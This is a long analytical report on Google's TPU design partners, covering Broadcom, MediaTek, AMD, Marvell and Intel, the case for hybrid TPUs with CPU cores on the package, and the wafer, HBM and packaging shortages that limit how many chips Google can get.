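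Preparing training data is steadier work, in which CPUs store and sort the data and decode images and video. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's Axion hosts have already "removed the host bottleneck caused by data preparation latency" in the TPU 8. They give no measurements, but if they are right, CPU cores in the TPU's package would help little with this work.

### What AMD could bring

AMD has already built a large chip of this type, the MI300A, which combines six GPU chiplets with three CPU chiplets in one package. AMD calls it an accelerated processing unit (APU). The CPU chiplets have a total of 24 Zen 4 cores and the GPU chiplets have 228 compute units, according to *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025). AMD uses TSMC's SoIC method to stack these processor chiplets on top of chiplets that hold a shared cache and handle input and output. Stacking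 allows many short connections between the layers and takes up less area than placing all the chiplets side by side.

The CPU and GPU in AMD's MI300A share 128 gigabytes of HBM, which can deliver up to 5.3 terabytes a second. In most AI servers, each processor has its own memory, and software copies data between them. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (2025) explains that the MI300A doesn't need those copies because both processors can read the data in place.

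The chip's best-known user is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, whose El Capitan supercomputer contains 44,544 of these chips, with more than a million CPU cores. El Capitan ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2025 (*SOLANET*, 2026). AMD can therefore make tens of thousands of such packages, and a demanding customer can run scientific work on them. But a TPU might need to sell in the millions, and El Capitan's ranking doesn't show how well such a package would train agents.

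In scientific computing the shared memory can help a lot. *Porting HPC Applications to AMD Instinct MI300A Using Unified Memory and OpenMP* (2024) compared the MI300A with systems that had separate CPUs and GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, on a simulation of air flowing around a motorcycle. The MI300A was significantly faster, mainly because the other systems spent time moving blocks of memory between CPU and GPU. The transfer share *f* was evidently large in this simulation, unlike in Alibaba's coding tasks. Programmers still have to take some care, because the speed of the MI300A's memory can vary significantly with how a program reserves it and which processor touches it first, according to *SOLANET*.

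In 2022 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that the company would make it much easier for customers to add their own designs to its chiplet platform (Patel, 2022, *AMD*). For a hybrid TPU, Google could supply the accelerator chiplets, and AMD could supply the CPU chiplets, the connections between the two and its experience in stacking them.

MediaTek also advertises packages that combine CPUs, accelerators and HBM, with up to 20,000 square millimetres of silicon, and says customers can include their own accelerators. It may be working on a hybrid TPU too. In June 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that MediaTek would develop a ninth-generation TPU, probably codenamed Triggerfish, with an added "simulation die", according to 凤凰网科技's *郭明錤：谷歌深化与联发科合作，开发升级版TPU押注AI智能体* (2026). The extra chiplet might manage the TPU locally and switch it between training and inference, but Kuo expected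 it to be used mainly for RL and coordinating agents. Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, which cites another research firm, FundaAI, describes the addition as a CPU tile in the same package as the accelerator.

These are analysts' reports, not announcements. If they are right, Google will have a TPU with CPU cores, designed by another company, a generation before the one AMD is reportedly working on. Google's desire for such a chip would then not be enough to explain why it turned to AMD.

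According to Kuo, Triggerfish would cost about 30% more than the TPU it is based on, and Google would order one to two million. The speed-up of 1.32 in the example above would roughly justify the higher price, but it required transfers to take up 30% of the cycle. The comparison is loose because the higher price also covers newer HBM and two to three times as much fast on-chip memory. Asianet Newsable's account of Kuo's note explains that the larger on-chip memory would keep more of the active work on the chip and reduce data movement. That could help even if the CPU cores made little difference.

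### Whether enough cores and memory would fit

Published experiments suggest that one package might hold enough CPU cores for agents' environments, although the most common worry about a hybrid is that they need far more. Alibaba's test ran 128 attempts for 32 GPUs, or four environments per GPU. Montgomery and colleagues ran batches of 256 attempts with their smaller model on eight GPUs, or 32 per GPU. A package with the MI300A's 24 cores would have six cores per environment in the Alibaba test and three-quarters of a core in the other. Environments can also share cores, because each one is idle while the model generates its next action.

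Memory is likely to be a tighter limit. If 32 environments each needed four gigabytes (an illustrative figure), they would fill all 128 gigabytes of the MI300A's memory and leave none for the model. They would take up 44% of the 288 gigabytes in a TPU 8i. HBM is too expensive and scarce to waste on copies of a software project. *BunshinRL* reduces the problem by letting environments share the memory contents they have in common. Google could also attach cheaper memory to the CPU cores, but this would require more connections at the edge of the package and remove some of the advantage of a single shared memory.

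The environments also run code that a model has written, so operators isolate them from one another and from the rest of the system. Otherwise, one attempt could interfere with another, which might distort the scores. Running this code in the same package as the model's weights would make isolation more important, whereas separate CPU servers provide some of it automatically.

Designers of a hybrid would also have to choose a fixed ratio of CPU cores to accelerators years before anyone used the chip. Training a model on a large collection of text needs few cores, while training an agent may need many, and the cores in the package would be idle whenever the work didn't suit them. The right ratio is also changing. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, about one watt for every six. Wong and Patel think future GPUs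 may need proportionally more CPU power, because accelerators are gaining efficiency faster than CPUs. If the CPUs are in separate servers, a data centre can add more of them.

Google could limit this waste by making the hybrid one of several TPUs and sending it only suitable jobs. Vahdat notes that Google introduced four TPU systems in the eighth generation within a year. Another version would still add a one-off design cost, and Google would have to predict demand for each version separately.

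AMD has the most relevant experience with on-package CPU cores, yet it has preferred separate CPUs for its main AI systems. This suggests that on-package cores aren't an obvious choice for AI, though Google's needs may differ. AMD's MI300X is a close relative of the MI300A, with two more GPU chiplets in place of the three CPU chiplets. The MI300A therefore has a quarter fewer GPU chiplets than the package could hold. AMD's newer MI455X also relies on separate CPUs, with one Venice processor for every four accelerators.

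Heat is another constraint. Patel put Nvidia's Hopper GPU at 700 watts alone and about 900 with a Grace CPU, so the CPU adds roughly 200 watts. When the two are separate, each can have its own cooling. In a single package, the cooling system has to remove all the heat from a smaller area, or the accelerator has to run slower. Stacking makes this harder, because heat from the lower chiplets has to pass through the ones above.

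*В Google вместе с AMD разрабатывают гибридный ИИ-ускоритель следующего поколения* (Открытые системы, 2026) also notes that graphics units built into ordinary processors are usually much slower than separate graphics cards, and that nobody knows whether a hybrid package could match a full TPU board. The comparison is a little unfair, since built-in graphics mostly go into small, cheap chips. The MI300A shows that a hybrid can be large and fast, but its CPU cores take space from the accelerator.

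### Axion and Nvidia's linked CPUs

Google could also use its own Axion cores in the hybrid. Using Axion as the host lets Google optimise the whole system, according to its *Our eighth generation TPUs*. If the hybrid contained AMD's x86 cores, Google would have to keep supporting both Axion and x86 processors.

Google might accept that for two reasons. First, AMD's CPU chiplets already exist and work in stacked packages, whereas Google would need to develop a chiplet version of Axion with suitable connections. Second, much of the software that agents practise on was written for x86. Gibson reported that AMD advertised x86 compatibility when it announced its host processors for the TPU 8tx. That compatibility would be more useful in cores that ran environments than in cores that only hosted the accelerator, but separate servers with AMD's Epyc processors would offer it too.

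AMD could also help build a package around Google's Arm-based cores. Google would then be paying for AMD's packaging skill and would not use its CPU designs. In 2022 Su indicated that AMD would use whichever technology a custom-chip customer preferred, and mentioned that some of AMD's own planned products would use Arm.

Nvidia instead keeps its CPUs in separate packages and connects them to its GPUs with fast links. In Grace Hopper, the CPU and GPU have separate memories, but each can use the other's directly through a link called NVLink-C2C. The machine that Raj and colleagues tested had 480 gigabytes of ordinary memory on the CPU side and 96 gigabytes of HBM on the GPU side. When a model is processing a long text, the system can move some of the intermediate results to the CPU's cheaper memory. Wong and Patel write that Nvidia designed Grace partly for this purpose.

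Before either product was on sale, Patel compared AMD's MI300 design with Nvidia's Grace Hopper and thought that no link between packages could match a transfer inside one. But Patel expected Nvidia's design to be easier to produce in large numbers because of its packaging and manufacturing cost. Patel also thought Nvidia would probably have the advantage in jobs that needed dozens or hundreds of servers, where the links between accelerators would matter more than anything inside a single package.

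Separate packages also let Nvidia change the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Grace Hopper has one CPU per GPU, while the newer Vera Rubin has one for every two. Each chip can have its own cooling, and neither takes space from the other. The link doesn't make tools run faster, as the 65% measured on the Grace machine shows, but on-package cores wouldn't necessarily either. Google could get much of the same benefit without AMD's CPU cores by giving Axion a faster connection to the TPU.

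## How Broadcom's exclusive role ended and who now does what

Broadcom was Google's only design partner for the TPU from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom still has a very large role, with a long-term agreement for future TPUs. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of them a year, but he no longer expects Broadcom to win every design. If the report about AMD is right, Google is continuing a move away from a single design partner that began with MediaTek.

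### From one partner to two

In September 2023, The Information reported that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. Google responded that it saw no change in the relationship. It kept Broadcom but also brought in a second company.

The Information reported in 2025 that Google would work with MediaTek on the seventh-generation TPU, with production planned for 2026. Google would lead the design of the core, and MediaTek would handle peripheral parts and the input/output (I/O) circuits, which carry data into and out of the chip. Unlike MediaTek, Broadcom helps develop the core, according to TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design*. Google reportedly chose MediaTek for its strong relationship with TSMC and its lower prices. By September 2025, TrendForce (2025) was calling the arrangement a "dual-sourcing strategy".

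The story seems to have been right that MediaTek was working on a TPU but wrong about which generation. The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, is a Broadcom product, and MediaTek's first TPU belongs to the eighth generation, which does go into production in 2026. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* still credits MediaTek with work on the seventh generation, probably because of that early report. The AMD rumour could be wrong in the same way, since a source who knows that two companies are working together may not know on which chip.

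### Which TPU 8 chip is MediaTek's

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference on 22 April 2026, but didn't say which partner had worked on which chip. Before the launch, Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* cited a report from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN that Broadcom was designing the training chip, codenamed Sunfish, and MediaTek the inference chip, codenamed Zebrafish. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* also reported this split before the launch, and Tom's Hardware did so afterwards.

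Tan contradicted this on 2 September, during Broadcom's quarterly call with analysts. He said Broadcom had begun shipping the TPU 8i to Google "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t", which had been "initiated earlier". StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* both include these words, so a transcription error is unlikely.

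Tan is the better source here, because Broadcom knows which chip it is shipping and he had nothing to gain from swapping the names. Analysts had reached the same conclusion months earlier. A week after the launch, Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) identified Zebrafish as the TPU 8t. Every account here that uses the codename assigns Zebrafish to MediaTek, and they differ only on whether it is the training chip or the inference chip. The early reports probably had MediaTek's codename right but matched it to the wrong product.

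MediaTek's first TPU is therefore the chip for large-scale training, not the "cost-efficient inference accelerator" described in Mujtaba's story. The TPU 8tx uses the 8t's silicon, so its AMD host processors work alongside a chip that MediaTek helped design.

### How Google and MediaTek divide the work

Broadcom sells Google a turnkey chip, a finished component with the HBM included. Counterpoint calls the arrangement with MediaTek "disaggregated" because Google does part of the supplier's job, designing the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the matrix arithmetic, and buying the HBM. MediaTek provides the I/O die, which connects the compute die to the outside.

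TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, describes a larger role for MediaTek, covering both the I/O design and the "backend design" of the 8t. If that layout work covers the whole package, MediaTek turns Google's logic for the compute die into a manufacturable layout, much as Broadcom does. If it covers only the I/O die, Google lays out the compute die itself, perhaps with help from a design-service firm that nobody has named.

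MediaTek does at least some layout in both accounts, which makes it a design partner. But if Counterpoint is right, MediaTek took over only part of Broadcom's old job, and Google took over another part. That would make it easier for Google to add partners, because each new one would need to supply only one piece of a package rather than a complete chip.

Splitting the work gives Google more to coordinate. If a connection between two pieces of silicon doesn't work, Google has to find out whether the fault lies in its own die, MediaTek's die or the memory it bought, whereas a single supplier delivering the finished chip would have to find the fault itself.

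The shipping dates are weaker evidence of how hard such chips are to develop than Tan suggested. Counterpoint had forecast in April that MediaTek's chip would enter production in late 2026, so the fact that it hadn't shipped by early September doesn't mean it was late. The 8t and 8i are also different designs, and this was MediaTek's first TPU, whereas Broadcom had worked on every generation for a decade.

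### What Broadcom's agreement promises

Broadcom disclosed its agreements with Google in a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 6 April 2026, about two weeks before the TPU 8 launch. A "Long Term Agreement" covers future TPUs, and a "Supply Assurance Agreement" covers parts for Google's AI racks.

Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives no volume, price or minimum purchase. It doesn't describe Broadcom as the exclusive partner or state that Broadcom will work on every chip in each generation. CGTN's *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) also noted that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. Broadcom's shares rose about 3% after the announcement, so investors evidently valued the deal without knowing its financial terms.

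The end date for Broadcom's TPU work is less clear than most news stories suggest. In the filing, the words "through up to 2031" directly follow the description of the rack components, so they may apply to both agreements or only to the one for components. CGTN applied the date to the chips as well. Tom's Hardware wrote that the filing secured Broadcom's role until "at least 2031", although the filing gives 2031 as a maximum. Broadcom has agreed to work on more than one future TPU generation, but the public wording doesn't guarantee it TPU work until 2031.

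The same notice describes a deal that will give Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom starting in 2027. The industry measures large orders by the electrical power the machines will draw. The deal depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". It gives Broadcom a second large buyer for TPUs, making Broadcom less dependent on how Google divides its own orders.

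### What Tan said about Google's other suppliers

On Broadcom's June call, Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis said there was a lot of concern about Broadcom's share of Google's business and asked whether the April agreement covered a fixed amount or a share. Tan called it "a commitment that is very substantial in dollars", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said "we like to win every design in that program" but accepted that Broadcom might not. Google needed so much more computing power, he added, that "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources for them".

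Some later accounts made this more dramatic. In *广发证券：市场低估联发科与谷歌合作潜力*, the Chinese business site TMTPost wrote that Broadcom had confirmed for the first time that Google was seeking other chip suppliers, and that Broadcom would therefore lose its exclusive position. Tan had described what Broadcom expected, not anything Google had told it, and he named no other supplier in that answer. Broadcom's exclusive position had also ended before the call, since Google had already announced the chip that MediaTek worked on.

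Tan's answer adds to the April filing. Google has apparently committed to spend a large sum with Broadcom, though Tan didn't claim a guaranteed share of the work. A commitment in dollars keeps the customer buying, but the supplier's share can still fall. Suppose, hypothetically, that Google had promised to buy $30 billion of TPUs a year from Broadcom and spent $40 billion a year on TPUs in total. Broadcom's share would be 75%. If Google's total rose to $100 billion and its purchases from Broadcom stayed the same, that share would fall to 30% without Google breaking its promise.

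Asked in June why Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would grow, Tan also said that custom AI chips would become much more expensive as designers added more memory and started "embedding CPU cores into the same XPUs". XPU is Broadcom's word for a custom AI accelerator. Tan didn't say which customer wanted such a chip, but his remark, made two months before the SemiAnalysis note, suggests that Broadcom, like MediaTek and AMD, could offer Google a hybrid TPU.

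By September Tan was more combative. Besides the comparison with MediaTek, Tan listed the circuit blocks and skills that Broadcom brings:

- the SerDes, circuits that turn many parallel signals into one very fast stream and back again
- the links between chips
- the integration of HBM and on-chip memory
- advanced packaging

Tan called these "very deep moats for any competitor to cross" and claimed that Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without having to redo a design. Broadcom was the only partner for most of that time, so Google can't learn much from this record about how a rival would have done.

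Two and a half weeks after the AMD story appeared, Tan also said that Broadcom planned to supply Google with TPUs worth "multi-tens of billions of dollars" every year for several years. He said it would meet demand in 2028 and 2029 with successive generations that it was already developing with Google. The tenth generation is due for mass production in 2028, so Broadcom very probably has a tenth-generation chip in development. If AMD has a project in that generation, it is most likely an additional chip, or one part of a chip, rather than a replacement for Broadcom's work.

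Google is nevertheless becoming a smaller part of Broadcom's business. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest buyer of custom accelerators in 2027 and 2028 and OpenAI to be second in 2028, which would leave Google third at best that year. The Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked why Google wasn't taking more chips when it kept saying it was short of them. Tan talked about financing for Anthropic and OpenAI but didn't explain Google's orders. Google may be giving some of its additional orders to MediaTek, or the two AI laboratories may simply be growing faster.

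Broadcom could remain the main supplier of TPUs overall even if a second partner took many of the orders for Google's own machines, because Anthropic is also expected to buy large numbers of them. Tan expects Anthropic to install five gigawatts of the TPU 8i in 2027. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated from Tan's forecasts that Broadcom would earn roughly $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's TPUs would bring in $55 billion to $60 billion, about half of the $115 billion in AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for its 2027 financial year. That estimate is probably high, because Tan warned that data centres might not be ready for all the planned capacity in time.

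Broadcom's part in that business may have narrowed since 2025, when SemiAnalysis described the company as delivering complete racks to Anthropic. When an analyst asked about racks and chips in June, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips."

### MediaTek's targets and its silence about Google

MediaTek has reportedly told investors that its first AI accelerator would enter mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. It also reportedly expects more than $2 billion in data-centre revenue and is aiming for 15–20% of the market in 2027. It has not named Google as the customer, and the clearest public statement that MediaTek has a TPU comes from the head of its main competitor.

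The production date fits the TPU 8t. It matches Counterpoint's forecast for Zebrafish and is consistent with Tan's remark in September that Broadcom's chip had shipped first. *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026) reported in early December that MediaTek's custom cloud chips were on the rise while its plans for cars had stalled.

MediaTek is still far smaller than Broadcom in this business. Broadcom's AI chips brought in $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September, though that figure covers all of its AI customers, and MediaTek has only just started.

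Counterpoint expects the gap to close quickly. It estimates that MediaTek will ship about 400,000 TPUs in 2026 and nearly five million in 2028, counting the 8t and a successor it calls the v8e (codenamed Humufish). Five million would be about 26% of all custom AI server chips, which implies a market of about 19 million, and would make MediaTek the second-largest supplier, after Broadcom. Tom's Hardware cites a TrendForce report that MediaTek first reserved 20,000 wafers of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for the programme and could need 150,000 by 2027.

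Counterpoint's 26% isn't directly comparable with MediaTek's own target. Counterpoint counts chips, and if MediaTek supplies only the I/O die and some design work, it earns much less per chip than Broadcom does from a turnkey TPU with memory included. MediaTek's share of revenue would then be well below its share of shipments. The forecast also depends on enough packaging capacity at TSMC and, for Humufish, at Intel.

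### Who has the ninth and tenth generations

MediaTek appears to have won more work on the ninth generation than on the eighth. The Chinese broker GF Securities reported, in a note relayed by TMTPost, that Google chose MediaTek over Broadcom and Qualcomm for Triggerfish, the chip with a possible CPU chiplet. TweakTown called this MediaTek's first exclusive order for a core TPU variant. In August, TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) credited MediaTek with "a major share" of ninth-generation orders.

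A generation now contains several chips, so one company can have an exclusive order for one chip while another has a major share of the generation. Commercial Times' supply-chain sources also expected MediaTek to keep its I/O and layout work on a training chip, the v9t, due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Counterpoint gives almost the same date for Humufish, so "v8e" and "v9t" may be two labels for one chip. None of these reports shows that Broadcom has lost the whole ninth generation, and Tan's remarks about its continuing TPU work suggest that it has not.

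In October, *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) reported that Google was said to be revising the design of its ninth-generation TPU and that mass production could slip. The headline also points to low yields of glass substrates, the base on which the silicon sits. On the same day, EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relayed a Commercial Times report that the design would first go to the foundry in January 2027 and that shipments would begin in the first quarter of 2028.

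Much of this comes from Commercial Times, a newspaper whose sources are institutional investors and people in the supply chain. TrendForce's August and September stories and the EconoTimes story all draw on it. Several matching headlines about MediaTek's share of the ninth generation may therefore come from a small group of people, as with the AMD rumour. Unlike that rumour, these reports give dates, so readers will soon be able to tell whether the sources were right.

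Google seems not to have assigned all of the tenth generation by August 2026, when TrendForce wrote that new SerDes circuits could let MediaTek bid for it. For the ninth generation, MediaTek used SerDes rated at 336 gigabits a second. The tenth needs 400 or 448, and MediaTek expects to have circuits that fast in the second half of 2027. Tan was already advertising 400-gigabit SerDes in June 2026, which suggests that Broadcom is about a year ahead, although he didn't say whether it was ready for a TPU.

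The schedule would be tight for MediaTek. The reported ninth-generation dates leave 12 to 14 months between sending the design to the foundry and the first shipments. If MediaTek sent a tenth-generation design to the foundry as soon as its new circuits were ready, the chip could ship between mid-2028 and early 2029. That could barely meet a 2028 production date, and a redesign like the one reported for the ninth generation would push it into 2029. Google would therefore have good reason to keep Broadcom on the tenth generation and talk to other chipmakers.

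Ten days after the AMD story, Liu (2026) described wide industry discussion about whether Broadcom and MediaTek would lose orders to Google's new partners. The article's headline, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, suggests that MediaTek's role would still grow.

### Five companies and four tests

In April, The Next Web counted four design partners: Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and Intel. That count is too high if "design partner" means a company that lays out at least part of the accelerator.

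In August 2026, Marvell disclosed an agreement with Google that gives Google a right to buy Marvell shares. Most of the chips that the press has linked to the agreement would work alongside the TPU. *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) reported that Marvell would design a networking chip for the v8e to reduce delays in moving data. Marvell's job would be close to MediaTek's work on the I/O die if this chip is a chiplet in the TPU's own package, but if it sits elsewhere on the board, Marvell is selling a separate part. The Next Web also wrote that Marvell was in talks about a memory processing unit and another inference TPU. Marvell would become a full design partner if the talks led to a contract for the inference TPU.

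The jobs reported for Intel are in packaging and manufacturing, and neither involves laying out the accelerator. Counterpoint wrote in April that MediaTek was proposing Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Humufish and that the method was still going through qualification. Saleem writes that Intel would also manufacture a companion chip, Marvell's networking chip, on its 18A or 18AP process.

There is good evidence for only two design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek. AMD has two rows in the table, one for its confirmed role supplying host processors and one for its unconfirmed role in the tenth-generation TPU.

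| Company and work | TPU generation | Best evidence | Lays out the accelerator | Own circuits in the chip | Packages the chip | Only sells a part beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom: physical design, circuit blocks, supply of finished chips | 2015 to Ironwood; TPU 8i; future TPUs | Filing and company statements | Yes | Yes | Arranges it | No |
| MediaTek: I/O die and some or all of the layout | TPU 8t; v8e and ninth generation reported | Statement by Broadcom's chief executive; analysts' notes and press reports for the details | At least in part | Yes | Reportedly arranges it | No |
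| Marvell: companion chips, including a networking chip | v8e reported | Company statement for the agreement; press reports for the chips | No evidence yet | Only if its chip is in the package | No | Probably |
| Intel: EMIB-T packaging; manufacture of Marvell's chip | v8e proposed | Analyst's note and press reports | No | No | Yes, if the method qualifies | No |
| AMD: host processors | TPU 8tx | Company statements | No | No | No | Yes |
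| AMD: unspecified project | Tenth | Analyst's note relaying "market chatter" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely |

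## Secure supply: which shortages another partner can relieve

AMD could provide Google with engineers and perhaps some of its own allocation at TSMC, but it has no chip factories. Intel is the clearest candidate to add capacity among the companies linked to the TPU, because it packages chips in its own plants. The wish for a secure supply therefore explains Google's interest in Intel much better than its reported interest in AMD.

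The supply argument for using several partners has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Scarce inputs limit how many TPUs Google can get.
2. Each partner has access to inputs that the others lack.
3. More partners therefore mean more TPUs and less risk of running short.

Making TPUs takes wafers, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Suppose, for illustration, that Google can get wafers for five million TPUs, memory for 4.5 million and packaging for four million, which limits it to four million TPUs. Packaging for another million would add only half a million TPUs, because the memory would then run out. A new design partner that brought none of the three would leave the limit at four million.

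Wafers and packaging are both in short supply, though a lack of finished data centres may also be a limit. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts in September that the company could ship "significantly more" than it forecast, but he wondered whether customers would install the chips in time. TSMC, however, sent staff to check construction and power at American data centres, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. Tan and Wei could both be right, because Tan's forecast depended heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which still rely on other companies' data centres.

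### Wafers

In July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the gap between demand and supply was "so big". TSMC had just raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% of it for advanced manufacturing processes. The gap was still large in October. Customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

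More wafers are coming, but slowly. Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call gives these dates for new factories using TSMC's 3-nanometre process:

- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027
- a further factory in Tainan: first half of 2028
- Japan: 2028

TSMC also expects to more than double its annual capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process in 2027. It is building all this capacity for all its customers, and Google doesn't add to it by hiring another designer.

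A partner might still get Google a larger share of the existing wafers, and MediaTek is the best example. According to Kuo's May 2026 post, *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, MediaTek was TSMC's third-largest customer for advanced processes in 2025. If demand for TPUs changes, TSMC can shift wafers between them and MediaTek's other products, which makes it less risky for TSMC to promise wafers. Kuo says TSMC therefore prefers MediaTek to order the wafers for the TPU's main compute die, even though Google designs that die itself. Google would lose this flexibility by ordering directly.

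AMD would be a less useful buffer. Its own server processors and AI chips also come from TSMC and are in heavy demand, and supply limits were a main topic of its November results call. AMD could give up some of its wafers for a TPU, but it would have fewer of its own chips to sell. It could also ask TSMC for more wafers, as TSMC's other customers do.

Having several designers request wafers for Google probably wouldn't help much either. Wei knows that customers are optimistic and said that when he adds up what they tell him, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also asks its customers' customers, the cloud companies, what they need, so it would have a good chance of noticing if Broadcom, MediaTek and AMD all requested wafers for the same growth in Google's demand.

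A second foundry would add wafers, so Google's reported talks with Samsung about making part of the tenth-generation Icefish chip could do more for its supply than an AMD design made at TSMC. However, TSMC's Wei said that learning a foundry's technology, making test chips and building up production takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, but if he is roughly right, Google would have had to start around 2023 to use a new foundry for a demanding chip in 2028. Samsung could more realistically start with a simpler part of the package.

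### Memory, CPUs and engineers

Memory makers are in an even stronger position than TSMC. On the July call, Wei said he was "really jealous" of a memory company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 86% compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Such a high margin in a business that has often had price wars suggests a severe shortage, though it doesn't measure how much HBM Google lacks. Tan said in September that the memory shortage could delay customers' use of Broadcom's chips.

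No design partner in the TPU programme makes HBM, so the supply is the same whether the partner or Google places the order. AMD does not make HBM either, and it already needs HBM for its own AI chips.

Marvell's custom HBM moves circuits from the processor into the bottom layer of the memory stack, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Marvell says this cuts the processor area devoted to HBM by about 60%. The memory chips above that layer stay the same, so the method doesn't produce any more memory. It also replaces the standard connection that makes it easier to switch memory makers.

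CPUs mostly compete with TPUs for the same TSMC wafers. Wei said that AI agents had revived demand for CPUs in data centres and that almost all CPU designers, whether they use x86, Arm or the open RISC-V design, were TSMC's customers. TSMC was working with them to divide its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips. Any CPU chiplets AMD supplied for a hybrid TPU would need TSMC wafers, just as its separate processors do. The hybrid might reduce the total number of CPUs needed, but only if its own CPU cores were busy enough to replace separate ones.

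Intel is the main exception because it makes server CPUs in its own factories. Google already has an agreement with Intel covering its Xeon server processors. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported that Microsoft signed a long-term one in November. According to the same article, Intel's advanced 18A process has improved, but 30% of the chips it produces still fail.

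Engineers are the only resource that every new design partner adds. Google works on several TPU generations at once, and a shortage of engineers limited its third TPU. If AMD's specialists in CPUs and chiplet stacking designed a whole chip or a difficult part of one, Google could develop a version that its existing partners had no time for.

Chipmakers don't usually publish how many engineers they assign to a customer, so it's hard to tell how scarce those engineers are. A new partner also creates work for Google's own staff, who have to explain the architecture, check the partner's design and adapt the compiler. If Google is short of those people, adding AMD could delay its other chips. Even after a design is finished, production has to wait for wafers, packaging and memory.

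### How Intel's packaging differs from TSMC's

Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". James (2026) reports in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* that TSMC's CoWoS packaging was sold out through 2027 and that Intel's EMIB was the only credible second source. A design partner can reserve CoWoS capacity early, as MediaTek reportedly did, but that only determines who gets the existing capacity, whereas Intel can add capacity because it has its own packaging lines.

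Both methods connect chiplets and HBM with wiring too fine for the substrate, the base of an ordinary package. In TSMC's original CoWoS, these wires run through an interposer, a slab of silicon between the chips and the substrate.

The size of that slab is limited because a chipmaking machine, which prints through a patterned mask called a reticle, can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time. By joining several exposures, TSMC can make an all-silicon interposer up to about 3.3 times the reticle area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. The seventh and eighth TPU generations use a newer version, CoWoS-L, whose interposer consists mostly of layers of wiring, with small silicon bridges embedded where chips need the densest links. It can reach 5.5 times the reticle area today, and TSMC promises more than 14 times by the end of the decade.

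Intel's EMIB embeds the bridges directly in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring chips, instead of using an interposer. Slower connections run through the substrate, which is much cheaper than silicon. Small bridges also waste less of each wafer, because cutting large rectangles out of a round wafer leaves a lot of unused silicon at the edge.

Ordinary EMIB has a drawback for AI chips because the bridge blocks power coming up through the substrate, so the current has to go around it. In EMIB-T, vertical connections carry the current straight through the bridge. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that this reduces voltage loss by 68% to 80%. The improvement matters most beside the HBM, because the newest memory needs both more data connections and a steadier power supply.

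Analysts disagree about how much better this makes EMIB-T. In a comment that 龙 relayed in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*, SemiAnalysis emphasised that EMIB escapes the reticle limit. Tom's Hardware objected that CoWoS-L had already largely escaped it, and that its interposer provides denser wiring across the whole package than Intel's substrate can. This is a good objection, and even Ahmad and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, rank EMIB-T behind CoWoS in several respects, including the capacitors and voltage regulators that TSMC can build into a package.

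Large packages can also warp, because their materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, and the bending can pull their contacts out of line. EMIB-T removes one source of stress by leaving out the interposer, but its packages can still warp. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a test package 240 millimetres square that Intel showed at a conference in 2026, though a TPU package would be much smaller.

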